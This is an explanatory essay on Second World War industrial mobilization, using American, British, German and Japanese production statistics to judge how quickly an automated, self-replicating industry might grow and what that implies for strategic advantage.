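# Wartime industrial mobilization as a benchmark for how fast machines could replicate

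## Growth in output and growth in productive capital

In an industrial mobilization, a country redirects its factories, workers and materials to war production, and its government may build new plants for the purpose. The fastest recorded cases date from the Second World War, mainly from 1940 to 1944. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence use them to judge an industry that does not exist yet, in which machines build more machines without human labour. The comparison bears on whether ordinary states, by mobilizing as they did in the war, could keep up with a state or company that owned such an industry.

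The speed at which machines could replicate matters because a lead in production is one proposed route to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all others combined. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The value of a head start depends on the speed of growth. If two industries both double every T years and one starts L years before the other, the earlier one is larger by a factor of 2^(L/T). In an economy that doubles every twenty years, roughly today's pace, a two-year start makes the earlier industry about 7 per cent larger. In an economy that doubles every year, it makes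 it four times as large. The independent researcher Carl Shulman took the reasoning further in a June 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He argued that with enough doublings, the leader could field thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival owns, and nuclear deterrence might fail. These arguments depend on the doubling time, which is easy to get wrong because a surge in factory output can look like growth in the factories themselves.

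### Output, capital and doubling times

Output is the amount an industry produces in a given period, such as aircraft per year. Productive capital is the stock of factories, machines and infrastructure available at a given moment to produce that output. A country can make more aircraft without adding machines by running its lathes at night or switching them from car parts to aircraft parts. It can also buy many lathes and get no extra aircraft for a year while the factory is built and the production line is set up. Output and capital tend to move together over decades, but they may not over the three or four years of a war.

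The annual multiplier is this year's quantity divided by last year's. A quantity with a steady multiplier m grows by a factor of m^t in t years, and setting m^t equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln m

where ln is the natural logarithm. (Some authors quote a continuous growth rate g instead. It equals ln m, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g.)

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put the annual multiplier for American fighter aircraft in the Second World War at 2.8 and the one for American and European artillery shells during the war in Ukraine at 1.7. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by the natural logarithm of the multiplier gives the doubling time. For the aircraft, this is 0.693 / 1.03 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months. For the shells, it is 0.693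 / 0.531 = 1.31 years, or about 16 months.

Both are doubling times of output. A multiplier of 2.8 for fighters per year doesn't show how fast the aircraft plants grew, or the machine shops that supplied them. The formula also assumes that the multiplier stays constant, so a doubling time calculated from two consecutive years may not apply to the third.

### Three factories

Suppose there are three factories, each with 100 machines.

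The first factory has 100 machines and makes cars until its owners convert it to aircraft. It produces 50 aircraft in the first year, while the owners retool it, and 400 in each later year, which is the most its machines and operators can make. Output rises eightfold between the first year and the second, which the formula converts to a doubling time of four months. After that, the multiplier falls to 1 and output stops doubling. The factory still has 100 machines, and because it has stopped making cars, its total production may not have risen at all.

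The second factory makes 400 tanks every year. If none are lost, the fleet grows linearly, from 400 tanks after the first year to 800, 1,200 and then 1,600. The fleet doubles in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. The factory's annual output and capital stay constant throughout.

The third factory makes the same kind of machine it uses. Given materials and power, each machine makes one more in a year, and the owners install every new one in the factory. The factory grows from 100 machines to 200 after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three, while its yearly output of new machines goes from 100 to 200 to 400. Capital and output both grow exponentially because each year's output is added to the capital.

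| Year | Converted factory: aircraft made in the year | Steady factory: tanks made so far | Self-building factory: machines at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 400 | 3,200 | 25,600 |

In the first two rows, the converted factory appears to grow by far the fastest. The numbers of tanks and machines happen to be equal in the fourth year, and linear and exponential growth are hard to distinguish from a few early points. The difference is clear by the eighth year.

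The self-building factory, however, has produced no weapons. Suppose its machines could also make tanks, at the steady factory's rate of four per machine per year, and its owners switched to tanks at the end of the third year. Its 800 machines would then make 3,200 tanks a year and overtake the steady factory's entire accumulated fleet in a little over five months. This ignores retooling, which would take time as in any other conversion. For the three years before the switch, its owners would have had many machine tools but no army. The benefits of growth in capital come late, and the delay gives everyone else an opportunity to act.

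Few owners could reinvest everything, and machines wear out. If each machine makes a new machines a year, the owners put a share s of the output back into the factory, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then the annual multiplier of capital is

m = 1 + s × a − d

With a = 1, full reinvestment (s = 1) and no wear (d = 0), m is 2 and capital doubles every year. If the owners divert half the output to something else, m falls to 1.5 and doubling takes just over 20 months. If a tenth of the machines also wears out each year, m is 1.4 and doubling takes a little over two years. When s × a equals d, reinvestment only replaces the machines that wear out, and the factory can run indefinitely without growing.

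### An industry that could copy itself

The third factory works only because someone else supplies its materials and power. A self-replicating industrial base is a set of automated mines, plants and robots that together can make everything needed to copy the set without outside help.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow, describes an array of machines, spread over a set of factories, that could reproduce as a whole because each makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines. It warns against reading "self-replicating robots" as machines that each build their own twin, which it expects individual robots to be unable to do. Many of the machines would look nothing like people. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, points out that a plant or an insect has to carry its whole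 means of reproduction inside one body, whereas an economy can use specialized factories and ship things between them.

Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) traces some of the links between industries. Steel needs iron ore, coal and electricity. Machinery needs steel, electronics and plastics, and a new factory needs concrete, steel and machinery. These dependencies are circular, so the doubling time of any single plant means little by itself. A robot factory that could double its robots in a month would still be limited by the supply of motors if the motor plants needed a year to double. An industrial base that could make everything except, say, bearings would grow only as fast as its owners could buy bearings.

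Nor does such a base have to spring up complete. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* there is a small model of an automated sector that reinvests all its net output while the old economy keeps feeding it. If its capital K grows by itself at rate g, and outsiders add a constant amount I each year, then

dK/dt = gK + I

and, starting from nothing, K = (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Early on this is close to I × t, a straight line like the tank fleet, because nearly all the growth is other people's investment. Later the exponential takes over: after ln 2 / g years, one doubling time, the sector adds more to its own capital than outsiders do, whatever the size of I. A larger I makes the sector proportionally bigger at every date but leaves its long-run growth rate at g. A young automated industry could therefore grow quickly for some time on the strength of ordinary factories, and its early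 growth would be poor evidence of how fast it could copy itself.

Present-day industry has most of the required parts. Its factories make machine tools (powered machines, such as lathes and grinders, that shape metal parts), which make the parts of more machine tools. But these machines need operators, and as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers." If each of the third factory's 100 machines starts with an operator, at the end of the first year there are 200 machines and still 100 operators. The factory could hire from its neighbours, but that wouldn't add workers to the economy as a whole, and the world's population grows by only about 1 per cent a year. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that with fewer workers per factory and per tool, each additional factory or tool is worth less. Wartime governments temporarily eased the shortage by bringing people without jobs into the workforce,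 but that supply runs out.

The scarcity of workers also explains why s, the share of output that goes back into capital, is so low today. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, so s × a barely exceeds d. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts machinery at 1.1 per cent of current US output and primary metals at 0.6 per cent. These shares are small because an economy with a nearly fixed workforce has little use for large numbers of new machines.

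Binder thinks production could keep growing even if machines could not do a few of the jobs. If people still had to perform one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that those workers can learn the remaining task and get to where the work is. Even if they can, production can grow no more than twentyfold until someone automates the last task, so the industry is not yet self-replicating.

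### How the war entered the debate about AI

The comparison goes back at least to June 2023, when Shulman was a guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Asked whether existing robots had the dexterity for much physical labour, he replied that there were also not very many of them. He compared the small robot industry with the enormous car industry and proposed converting car production to robots, as American industry had converted to military production in the Second World War. Some minutes later he discussed how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another such set. For this doubling time he used evidence such as the cost of robots and how quickly living things reproduce, rather than the wartime conversion. Later writers have not always separated the two questions as clearly.

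In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd turned the first idea into rough estimates. He cited the car companies that switched to making planes and tanks, and added that once robot makers had used up the existing factories, they would have to build new ones, which could take significantly longer. Readers then discussed the wartime parallel, and one thought it the right benchmark for the speed of a build-up run by people and a lower bound for one directed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

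AI 2027 combines the two ideas. In its scenario, superintelligent systems convert existing factories to robot production, and the robots then help build better factories. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, defended its speed in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by pointing to Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built at the government's request, but he was sceptical that AI would outpace the wartime planners by as much as the scenario expects.

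In May 2025 Forethought focused on the doubling of robots and other physical capital, and in 2026 Binder focused on that of the whole economy. Binder's method uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and American military planners later adopted them because they feared a war with the Soviet Union and wanted to know how fast industry could remobilize.

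In April 2026 Denain and Rivière used figures from the war to compare how fast production of several weapons and materials grew before and after a sudden rise in demand, and they applied the results to robots. They assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and mostly left robots that build robots for later study.

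## How fast wartime production rose

As measured by the Federal Reserve's production indexes, American aircraft output grew 28-fold between 1939 and 1944, steel output almost doubled, and clothing output fell by 5 per cent. The indexes set each industry's 1939 output at 100. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, reprints them for thirteen industries. The table below shows seven of these, along with real gross national product (GNP, the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year, adjusted for price changes) on the same scale.

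| Output, 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Doubling time, 1940–42 | Doubling time, 1940–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives and ammunition | 140 | 424 | 2,167 | 3,803 | 2,033 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Aircraft | 245 | 630 | 1,706 | 1,842 | 2,805 | 9 months | 14 months |
| Shipbuilding | 159 | 375 | 1,091 | 1,815 | 1,710 | 9 months | 14 months |
| Locomotives | 155 | 359 | 641 | 770 | 828 | 12 months | 20 months |
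| Aluminium | 126 | 189 | 318 | 561 | 474 | 18 months | 25 months |
| Industrial chemicals | 127 | 175 | 238 | 306 | 337 | 26 months | 34 months |
| Steel | 131 | 171 | 190 | 202 | 197 | 3.7 years | 6.8 years |
| Real GNP | 108 | 127 | 151 | 178 | 193 | 4.1 years | 4.8 years |

The last two columns show how long output took to double, based on the average annual multiplier over each period. The aircraft index rose by a factor of 11.45 in the four years from 1940 to 1944, so its average annual multiplier was the fourth root of 11.45, or 1.84. The doubling time was therefore ln 2 / ln 1.84 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months. Over the first two years, the multiplier averaged 2.64 and output doubled in a little under 9 months. Steel's four-year average was only 1.107, which gives a doubling time of 6.8 years.

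### Weapons, metals and the whole economy

As a rule, the narrower and more finished the product, the faster its output grew. Weapons output doubled in about a year, aluminium output in about two years, and steel output and national product in five to seven years. The pattern also held within the aircraft industry. *The Production Record*, a chapter in a history of the US Army Air Forces, lists 61 heavy bombers produced in 1940 and 16,045 in 1944, which is a doubling every six months. Output of all military aircraft together doubled every twelve months.

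Metal output grew much less than munitions output. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) values each year's munitions at August 1943 unit costs, so that price changes do not distort the comparison. By this measure, munitions output rose more than sevenfold between 1941 and 1944. Over the same period, steel output rose by 8 per cent and refined copper output by 1 per cent, so much of the metal in the additional munitions must have been diverted from other products.

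Some raw materials, however, grew as fast as weapons. Losman and colleagues reprint figures showing that American output of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, rose from 439,000 long tons in 1940 to 6.2 million in 1943, doubling about every nine months. Output of chrome ore rose from 3,000 tons to 160,000 over the same period. The country had relied on imported chrome, and its own mines started from almost nothing. Coal was already an enormous industry, and at its wartime growth rate its output would have taken nine years to double. How small an industry was at the start seems to explain at least as much of the difference in growth rates as how finished its product was.

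The starting year matters too. Measured from 1939, steel output and the economy as a whole both took a little over five years to double. Steel looks slower in the table only because its output had already risen by 31 per cent in 1940.

National product is the hardest of these series to measure. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, puts its real growth from 1939 to 1944 at 52 per cent, which would mean a doubling time of more than eight years. The series in the table gives 93 per cent in 1982 dollars. Losman and colleagues take it from the 1990 *Economic Report of the President*. It is the later official estimate and the better one to use.

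The older figure rests on wartime estimates in 1939 dollars. The War Production Board's estimates on that basis rise by only 22 per cent between 1941 and 1944, against 52 per cent in the later series. The two approaches nearly agree for 1939 to 1941, at roughly 25 and 27 per cent. Almost all of the disagreement therefore comes from after 1941, when weapons became a large part of output and statisticians had to decide what they would have cost before the war.

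The Board's conversion implies that the goods and services the government bought for the war cost 59 per cent more in 1944 than in 1939. Yet according to *The Production Record*, the average cost of a B-17 bomber fell by about a third between 1939–41 and 1944. War spending also covered soldiers' pay and much else, so the cost of one bomber doesn't show how prices changed overall. But if officials allowed for more inflation than there was in arms prices, they understated the country's output, and this probably accounts for much of the gap.

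### A small base, a steep middle and a plateau

Monthly American aircraft output doubled about five times between January 1940 and March 1944, then declined. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of statistical tables from the Army Air Forces, the military accepted 255 aircraft from American factories in January 1940 and 838 that December. Monthly acceptances nearly tripled to 2,464 by December 1941, then grew by a factor of 2.2 to 5,489 by December 1942 and by a factor of 1.6 to 8,781 by December 1943. They peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and fell to 6,585 by the end of that year.

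Tank production started from an even smaller base. Gropman notes that the United States built only 35 tanks between 1918 and 1933, and 309 in 1940. In 1943 it built 29,500, so annual output doubled about every five and a half months on average between 1940 and 1943. In 1944 it fell to 17,565, according to the War Production Board.

The choice of year can therefore make wartime growth look impressively fast. Heavy bomber output grew more than eightfold from 1941 to 1942, doubling about every four months, but rose only 69 per cent from 1943 to 1944. The ammunition index rose by a factor of 5.1 from 1941 to 1942. Two more years at that rate would have taken it above 56,000 by 1944, but it reached only 2,033. For fighters, Denain and Rivière use an annual multiplier of 2.8 in their work on robots. The acceptances in *Aircraft and Equipment* give lower multipliers of 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6 for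 the four years from 1941 to 1944, so the 2.8 must rest on a different starting year or a different count. At their average of 2.2, fighter output doubled every ten to eleven months rather than every eight.

The plateau is harder to interpret than the rise, because it reflected both lower demand and limits on production. *The Production Record* attributes the fall in aircraft numbers after March 1944 to lower requirements, and reports that the government cut aluminium production that year for fear of a surplus. The War Production Board began 1944 with a munitions target of $68.8 billion and had lowered it to $62.1 billion by December, partly because the forces were losing fewer aircraft in combat than expected. But the Board conceded that it made some of the cuts because production could not expand as fast as the military wanted, and by then workers were scarce. It is uncertain how much higher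 output could have gone.

Growth in total industrial production slowed earlier, while aircraft output was still climbing steeply. TIME reported that in January 1943 the Federal Reserve's index of total industrial production was 89 per cent above its level before the war in Europe, but only 16 per cent above January 1942. Production experts hoped for perhaps another 10 per cent by midsummer and thought that would be about the limit.

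The indexes also have defects. The aircraft index rises by only 8 per cent from 1942 to 1943, although the number of aircraft rose by 80 per cent and their total weight by far more. The 1943 value looks wrong, but neither doubling time in the table depends on it. The ammunition index falls by almost half in 1944, whereas the War Production Board's valuation of ammunition at fixed unit costs rises by 16 per cent.

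The way the Federal Reserve measured arms production may be part of the trouble. TIME's *More Arms in the FRB Index* reported that when the Federal Reserve revised its index in 1941 to give arms more weight, it measured production at government arsenals and shipyards by hours worked. This method misses gains in output per hour, which were large in aircraft plants. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) shows that the airframe weight accepted per employee rose from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. If the Federal Reserve also estimated private aircraft production from hours, its index would greatly understate the actual growth.

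### Counting aircraft and weighing them

A single-seat trainer and a four-engined bomber each count as one aircraft. Trainers made up almost half of the military aircraft that American factories delivered in 1941, but only 8 per cent in 1944. Airframe weight, the weight of an aircraft's structure without its engines, accounts for this change, and *The Production Record* treats it as the more accurate measure. The table gives both the number of aircraft and the airframe weight, which includes spare parts.

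| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight, million pounds | Annual multiplier | Pounds per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 24.6 | | 4,100 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 4,700 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 | 6,600 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 | 8,800 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 | 11,400 |

Over the four years, the number of aircraft grew 16-fold, doubling every 12 months, and their weight grew 45-fold, doubling every 9 months. The Federal Reserve index gives a doubling time of 14 months. All three doubling times are defensible for the same industry and period, but the longest is more than 50% longer than the shortest.

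The measures also differ on when growth ended. In 1944 the factories made 12 per cent more aircraft but 45 per cent more airframe by weight. The monthly weights in *Aircraft and Equipment*, which exclude spares, peaked in May 1944, two months after the number of aircraft did. Weight is the better guide to how much metal and work went into production, but it is less useful for judging how many places an air force could defend at once, where the number of aircraft matters.

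Ships pose the same problem on a larger scale. The War Production Board counted 30,889 ships for 1944, with a landing craft and a battleship each counting as one. Construction of landing craft alone rose from 8,000 displacement tons in 1941 to 1.5 million in 1944, doubling about every five months. Over the same years, the value of all ships at fixed unit costs took nearly 13 months to double, and the Federal Reserve's shipbuilding index took 16. Tons are also ambiguous, because navies usually give displacement, the weight of the ship itself, while merchant shipbuilders usually give deadweight, the load a ship can carry. How fast yards built individual ships is a separate question, and the best-known case is the cargo vessels called Liberty ships.

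### Britain, Germany and Japan

*The Production Record* sets American aircraft output beside that of three other powers.

| Year | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | 7,940 | 8,295 | 4,467 |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 15,049 | 10,826 | 4,768 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 20,094 | 11,776 | 5,088 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 23,672 | 15,556 | 8,861 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 26,263 | 25,527 | 16,693 |
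| 1944 | 96,318 | 26,461 | 39,807 | 28,180 |
| Doubling time, 1940–44 | 12 months | 4.9 years | 26 months | 19 months |
| Doubling time, 1942–44 | 24 months | 12 years | 18 months | 14 months |

Output in Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States peaked in 1944, although British output had barely risen since 1943. Britain expanded earliest, nearly doubling its output in 1940 alone, and was growing little by the time the others were accelerating. Germany and Japan expanded late, but from 1942 to 1944 both increased their unit output faster than the United States did, Germany while under Allied bombing.

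Measuring output by weight reverses that result for Germany. As its position in the war worsened, Germany shifted from bombers to small defensive fighters, which rose from about a quarter of its aircraft in 1941 to 65 per cent in 1944. The average German airframe shrank from about 7,000 pounds to little more than 4,000. The number of aircraft Germany produced grew by 64 per cent in 1943 and 56 per cent in 1944, but their total airframe weight grew by only 48 and 23 per cent. From 1942 to 1944, the doubling time of output by weight was about 28 months for Germany and about 13 for the United States.

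The difference in scale was also much greater by weight. In 1944 the United States produced 961 million pounds of airframes even without spares, roughly twice the combined output of Britain (209 million), Germany (about 175 million) and Japan (a little over 100 million). Ford's Willow Run plant alone produced 92 million pounds, more than half the German total.

The War Production Board estimated the total output of combat munitions in the United States and the Axis countries, valuing both at the same American prices. American output rose from $20.5 billion in 1942 to $43.5 billion in 1944. Combined Axis output rose from $25.3 billion in 1942 to a peak of $29 billion in 1943, then fell to $27 billion in 1944. The Axis totals are rougher than the American ones because the Board made these estimates before the war with Japan had ended.

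### Gropman's case against a production miracle

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) called the American industry's wartime output the "aircraft-production miracle" and warned that in another war the country might have to repeat it in one year instead of five. Gropman, writing for the US National Defense University half a century later, rejects the word "miracle". The United States had abundant raw materials, excellent transport, advanced technology and a large, skilled workforce, and two oceans kept enemy bombers away from its factories. Its industry was also coming out of a depression, so the percentage increases start from a low base. Given these advantages, Gropman finds the output effective but unremarkable, and argues that Germany improved its performance more once it gave up planning for a short war. His claim about Germany is supported by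 the number of aircraft built after 1942, but not by their weight.

He also compares the war with an ordinary peacetime boom. Total industrial production rose by 53 per cent from 1921 to 1925 and by only 25 per cent from 1941 to 1945. The choice of years helps his argument a good deal, since 1921 was a slump year, while the wartime period leaves out the rapid growth of 1940 and includes the cutbacks of 1945. When he ends both periods a year earlier, wartime growth is higher, at 45 per cent compared with 38. Even so, the comparison shows that the growth of industry as a whole was ordinary compared with the growth of arms production. Gropman puts overall industrial growth at about 15 per cent a year from 1939, which doubles output in five years. He attributes the surge in weapons production to the conversion of existing industry and to government money for new plant.

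In a note on tank production, Gropman says the speed with which the United States reached its maximum output was more impressive than the amount, but he thinks it could have been faster. The government set up its first agency to study mobilization in August 1939 and the last of its supervisory agencies in May 1943, less than a year before aircraft output peaked. In between, the military services, civilian officials and business fought over who should control production. The doubling times in these tables record what one country managed. A better-organized government with the same factories might have shortened them, so they are not a limit on what people and machines of the 1940s could do.

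## Converting existing factories and employing idle workers

American war production grew about 36-fold between 1939 and 1943, mainly because the country turned its economy over to war. The economy itself grew much less. War output in any year is the arms share, the fraction of total output that consists of war production, multiplied by total output:

W = a × Y

Over a period of years the growth factors of the share and the total multiply, so their logarithms add:

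ln(W₂/W₁) = ln(a₂/a₁) + ln(Y₂/Y₁)

Losman and colleagues quote an arms share of 2 per cent in 1939, 10 per cent in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1943, a 20-fold rise in four years. Real GNP grew by a factor of 1.78 over the same period. Together, these figures imply that war output doubled a little over five times. The rising share accounted for 4.3 of those doublings, or about five sixths, and the growing economy for 0.8.

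These shares are rounded, and a small starting figure can easily be wrong, but this hardly affects the result. If the 1939 share had been 1.5 per cent, its rise would have accounted for 85 per cent of the growth instead of 84.

War output's share of the American economy could rise at most 2.5-fold from 40 per cent, or 1.3 doublings, and the population would starve before the share reached 100 per cent. Four more years of growth at the 1939 to 1943 pace would have made war output 14 times as large as the entire American economy of 1943.

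In practice the limit was nearer half of national income. American military spending levelled off at about 42 per cent. Britain reached about 55 per cent and Germany about 70, but Britain relied on American supplies and Germany on the countries it occupied. The share that each country provided itself peaked at between 47 per cent of net national product (output after allowing for the wear of capital) in Britain and 66 per cent in the Soviet Union, where it fell the following year. A country that starts at 2 per cent therefore has about five doublings of this kind available, compared with fewer than three for a country that starts at 10 per cent.

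The Soviet Union also shows that growth in arms production can be a poor guide to growth in the whole economy. Between 1940 and 1942, total Soviet output fell by about a third under the German invasion, but war output more than doubled because the military share of the total rose from 17 to 61 per cent.

### What civilians gave up

The historian Harold Vatter, whom Losman and colleagues quote, concluded that almost all American war output came from GNP growth and a drop in civilian investment. Multiplying the shares by real GNP shows that his conclusion does not contradict the five-sixths figure.

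| Year | Arms share | Real GNP, billions of 1982 dollars | War output | All other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2% | 717 | 14 | 702 |
| 1941 | 10% | 909 | 91 | 818 |
| 1943 | 40% | 1,276 | 510 | 766 |

From 1939 to 1943, war output rose by $496 billion and total output by $560 billion, so non-war output grew by 9 per cent. War production's share of total output rose twentyfold because nearly all the additional output went to the war. If the economy had stayed at its 1939 size, the same increase in that share would have cut non-war output by almost 40 per cent.

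Up to 1941, more of the new output went to civilian use than to the war. After 1941, war output grew by $420 billion but the whole economy grew by only $367 billion, so other output fell by about 6 per cent.

Consumers bore little of this, at least in the statistics. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025), the economic historian Hugh Rockoff finds that real consumption dipped from 1941 to 1942, then rose every year, and stayed above its 1940 level throughout the war. He warns that price controls, rationing and the disappearance of many durable goods make consumption hard to measure. The older GNP series that Gropman uses, however, implies that output other than arms fell by about 7 per cent from 1939 to 1944, if the arms share was still 40 per cent in 1944.

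### Idle workers and underused plants

The United States could expand both kinds of output because it entered the war years with much unused capacity. Real GNP in 1939 was only 1 per cent higher than in 1929. Losman and colleagues put unemployment at around 17 per cent at the end of the 1930s. They describe industry's use of its plant as extremely low, which let factories take on the first large government orders easily. Rockoff cites a different series, in which unemployment fell from 10.9 per cent in May 1940 to 1.5 per cent in August 1945.

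With a fixed labour force, the fall in unemployment from 17 to 1.5 per cent would raise employment by 19 per cent, and the fall from 10.9 per cent would raise it by 11 per cent. Both increases are far too small to explain a 78 per cent rise in output. The rest came from hiring people who had not been looking for work (especially housewives), moving farm workers into industry, running machines for longer hours, and building new plant.

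Some of the growth seems to have been recovery from the Depression. If the economy had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1929, it would have produced about $1,012 billion in 1941 and $1,042 billion in 1942. Actual output was $909 billion in 1941 and $1,080 billion in 1942. By this rough comparison, the economy was catching up with its old path until 1942 and did not go well beyond it until 1943, when output was 19 per cent above it.

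The early orders were also small. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that barely 5 per cent of real American defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war took place before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then, American factories had completed one in twelve of the aircraft they would build over the same period. Almost nothing except machine tools was rationed.

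According to Gropman, five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. But the armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945, so they alone took in twice as many people as had been unemployed. Idle capacity was enough for two years of modest rearmament, but the much larger growth of 1942 and 1943 needed factories and workers that were already busy.

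### How the car industry stopped making cars

By 1941 the car industry was one of the busiest in the country. According to Field (2018), *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, defence spending and foreign orders raised people's incomes, and car production in the first half of the year approached its 1929 level. Cars used materials that were needed for weapons. In 1939 the industry consumed 18 per cent of the country's steel, 80 per cent of its rubber, 34 per cent of its lead and between 10 and 14 per cent of its copper, tin and aluminium.

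Government economists wanted to cut car production early. The manufacturers resisted, wrongly claiming that they could convert only a small part of their plant to military work. Officials in the Office of Production Management shared a more reasonable fear, that factories and workers would stand idle between the last cars and the first large military orders. The two sides agreed on modest cuts, which began in August 1941.

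After Pearl Harbor the government moved quickly:

- From 1 January 1942 it banned all sales of cars, trucks and parts, including deliveries of vehicles that customers had already ordered.
- From 22 February it banned the production of passenger cars, commercial trucks and parts for them.
- It held back the 520,000 unsold cars in dealers' hands for buyers with a special permit.

The companies sent half-finished assemblies to be melted down, along with many of their specialized tools and dies, which are shaped blocks that each stamp or form one particular part. A die for a 1942 car door, for example, was useful to the military only for its steel. The companies kept their buildings, general-purpose machines, engineers, and workers. Strictly speaking, conversion therefore reduced the industry's productive capital before anyone added to it.

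Design work on new cars stopped for thirty months. Civilian production resumed in October 1945, more than three and a half years after the ban.

Field dates the height of economic mobilization to November 1943, 21 months after the ban on car production, and monthly aircraft output peaked four months later. Field finds that transport equipment other than cars, chiefly aircraft and ships, rose from 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7 per cent in 1944, then fell to 2.7 per cent by 1948. New plants account for part of that rise, so the 21 months cover building new factories as well as converting old ones. A single workshop with a simple product could convert much faster.

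Some of these changes were far stranger than switching from cars to trucks. Losman and colleagues' examples include silverware makers that produced surgical instruments, a refrigerator company that made machine guns, and a burial vault manufacturer that made 100-pound bombs.

Car makers found aircraft harder to build than those examples suggest. Ford's bomber plant, Willow Run, was a new building, but Ford ran it with the methods of a car factory, which depend on making the same thing for a long time. The military kept changing the design as reports came in from combat. According to Field, Ford and other mass producers objected to the changes and eventually refused to accept more. Thousands of finished aircraft then flew from the factory to one of 19 modification centres, where mechanics tore out newly installed equipment and replaced it. The production figures count these aircraft as complete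 when they left the line, so the figures somewhat overstate how quickly usable aircraft became available.

Field thinks the wartime achievement came largely from applying what American companies had learned from making cars and refrigerators between the wars. The country had these methods and most of the skills before it converted any factories. Most of the designs were ready too. Of the 21 American aircraft types with production runs above 5,000, 18 had flown before Pearl Harbor.

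### Ratings, bans and allotments

A car maker that wanted to build aircraft engines still had to compete for metal with every other company that had a war contract. The government first responded by ranking orders. Losman and colleagues describe a scale of letters and numbers on which, for example, an A-1-a order went ahead of an A-1-b order. Buyers sent certificates with their orders, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. In 1941 the certificates covered about three hundred classes of goods.

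The government used bans alongside the ratings. Inventory Orders were meant to stop companies from hoarding scarce materials. Limitation Orders banned production of particular goods except under military contract, and one issued in April 1942 restricted non-essential construction. Material Orders kept important materials out of civilian products, such as chrome out of cars and tin out of ornaments.

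A ranking is weak because it contains no quantities. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of copper a month and receives top-rated orders for 150. The mill must serve these customers before everyone else, but the rating doesn't determine which of them should go short. Each buyer has a reason to ask for more than it needs and to order early. If officials respond to the shortage by giving more orders the top rating, the rating means less. American officials added more grades as supplies tightened, which mostly created more confusion.

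The U.S. government didn't know what individual companies could make or what they needed. In the first half of 1942 it introduced the Production Requirements Plan to collect this information, but the plan showed serious defects almost as soon as it operated on a large scale. In November 1942 the War Production Board announced its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, which began in 1943.

Under the new plan, officials compared the military's requirements with the expected supply of copper, aluminium and special steels, then allotted specific amounts to particular users. In the mill example, they would have divided the 100 tons before anyone placed an order, so a company without an allotment would have known it could not start work. Losman and colleagues report that the plan resolved most materials problems by the end of 1943.

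The government also paid copper companies a premium of 17 cents a pound on whatever they produced above a quota. This made high-cost mines worth running while keeping the ordinary price low. In 1943 the premium applied to about 21 per cent of the copper supply and cost almost $25 million. Paying every producer enough to get the same output would have cost more than five times as much. Copper output still barely grew, and the controls worked mainly by moving metal from one user to another.

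It is less clear how much of the surge these controls explain. The bans on civilian goods came early and released materials and workers that the arms industry could not have obtained otherwise. But aircraft and ammunition output had already soared in 1942, under the failing system of ratings, before the Controlled Materials Plan took effect. Bernard Baruch, a financier who advised the government on mobilization, and the War Resources Board had both recommended central control in 1939, but business and the public would not yet accept it. An earlier plan might have prevented a good deal of waste in 1942.

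### Field's evidence that productivity fell

As this waste might suggest, Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, concludes that factories became less efficient while they produced record quantities of weapons. He estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, fell by 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, or about 10 per cent in total, and by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. It had risen by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941.

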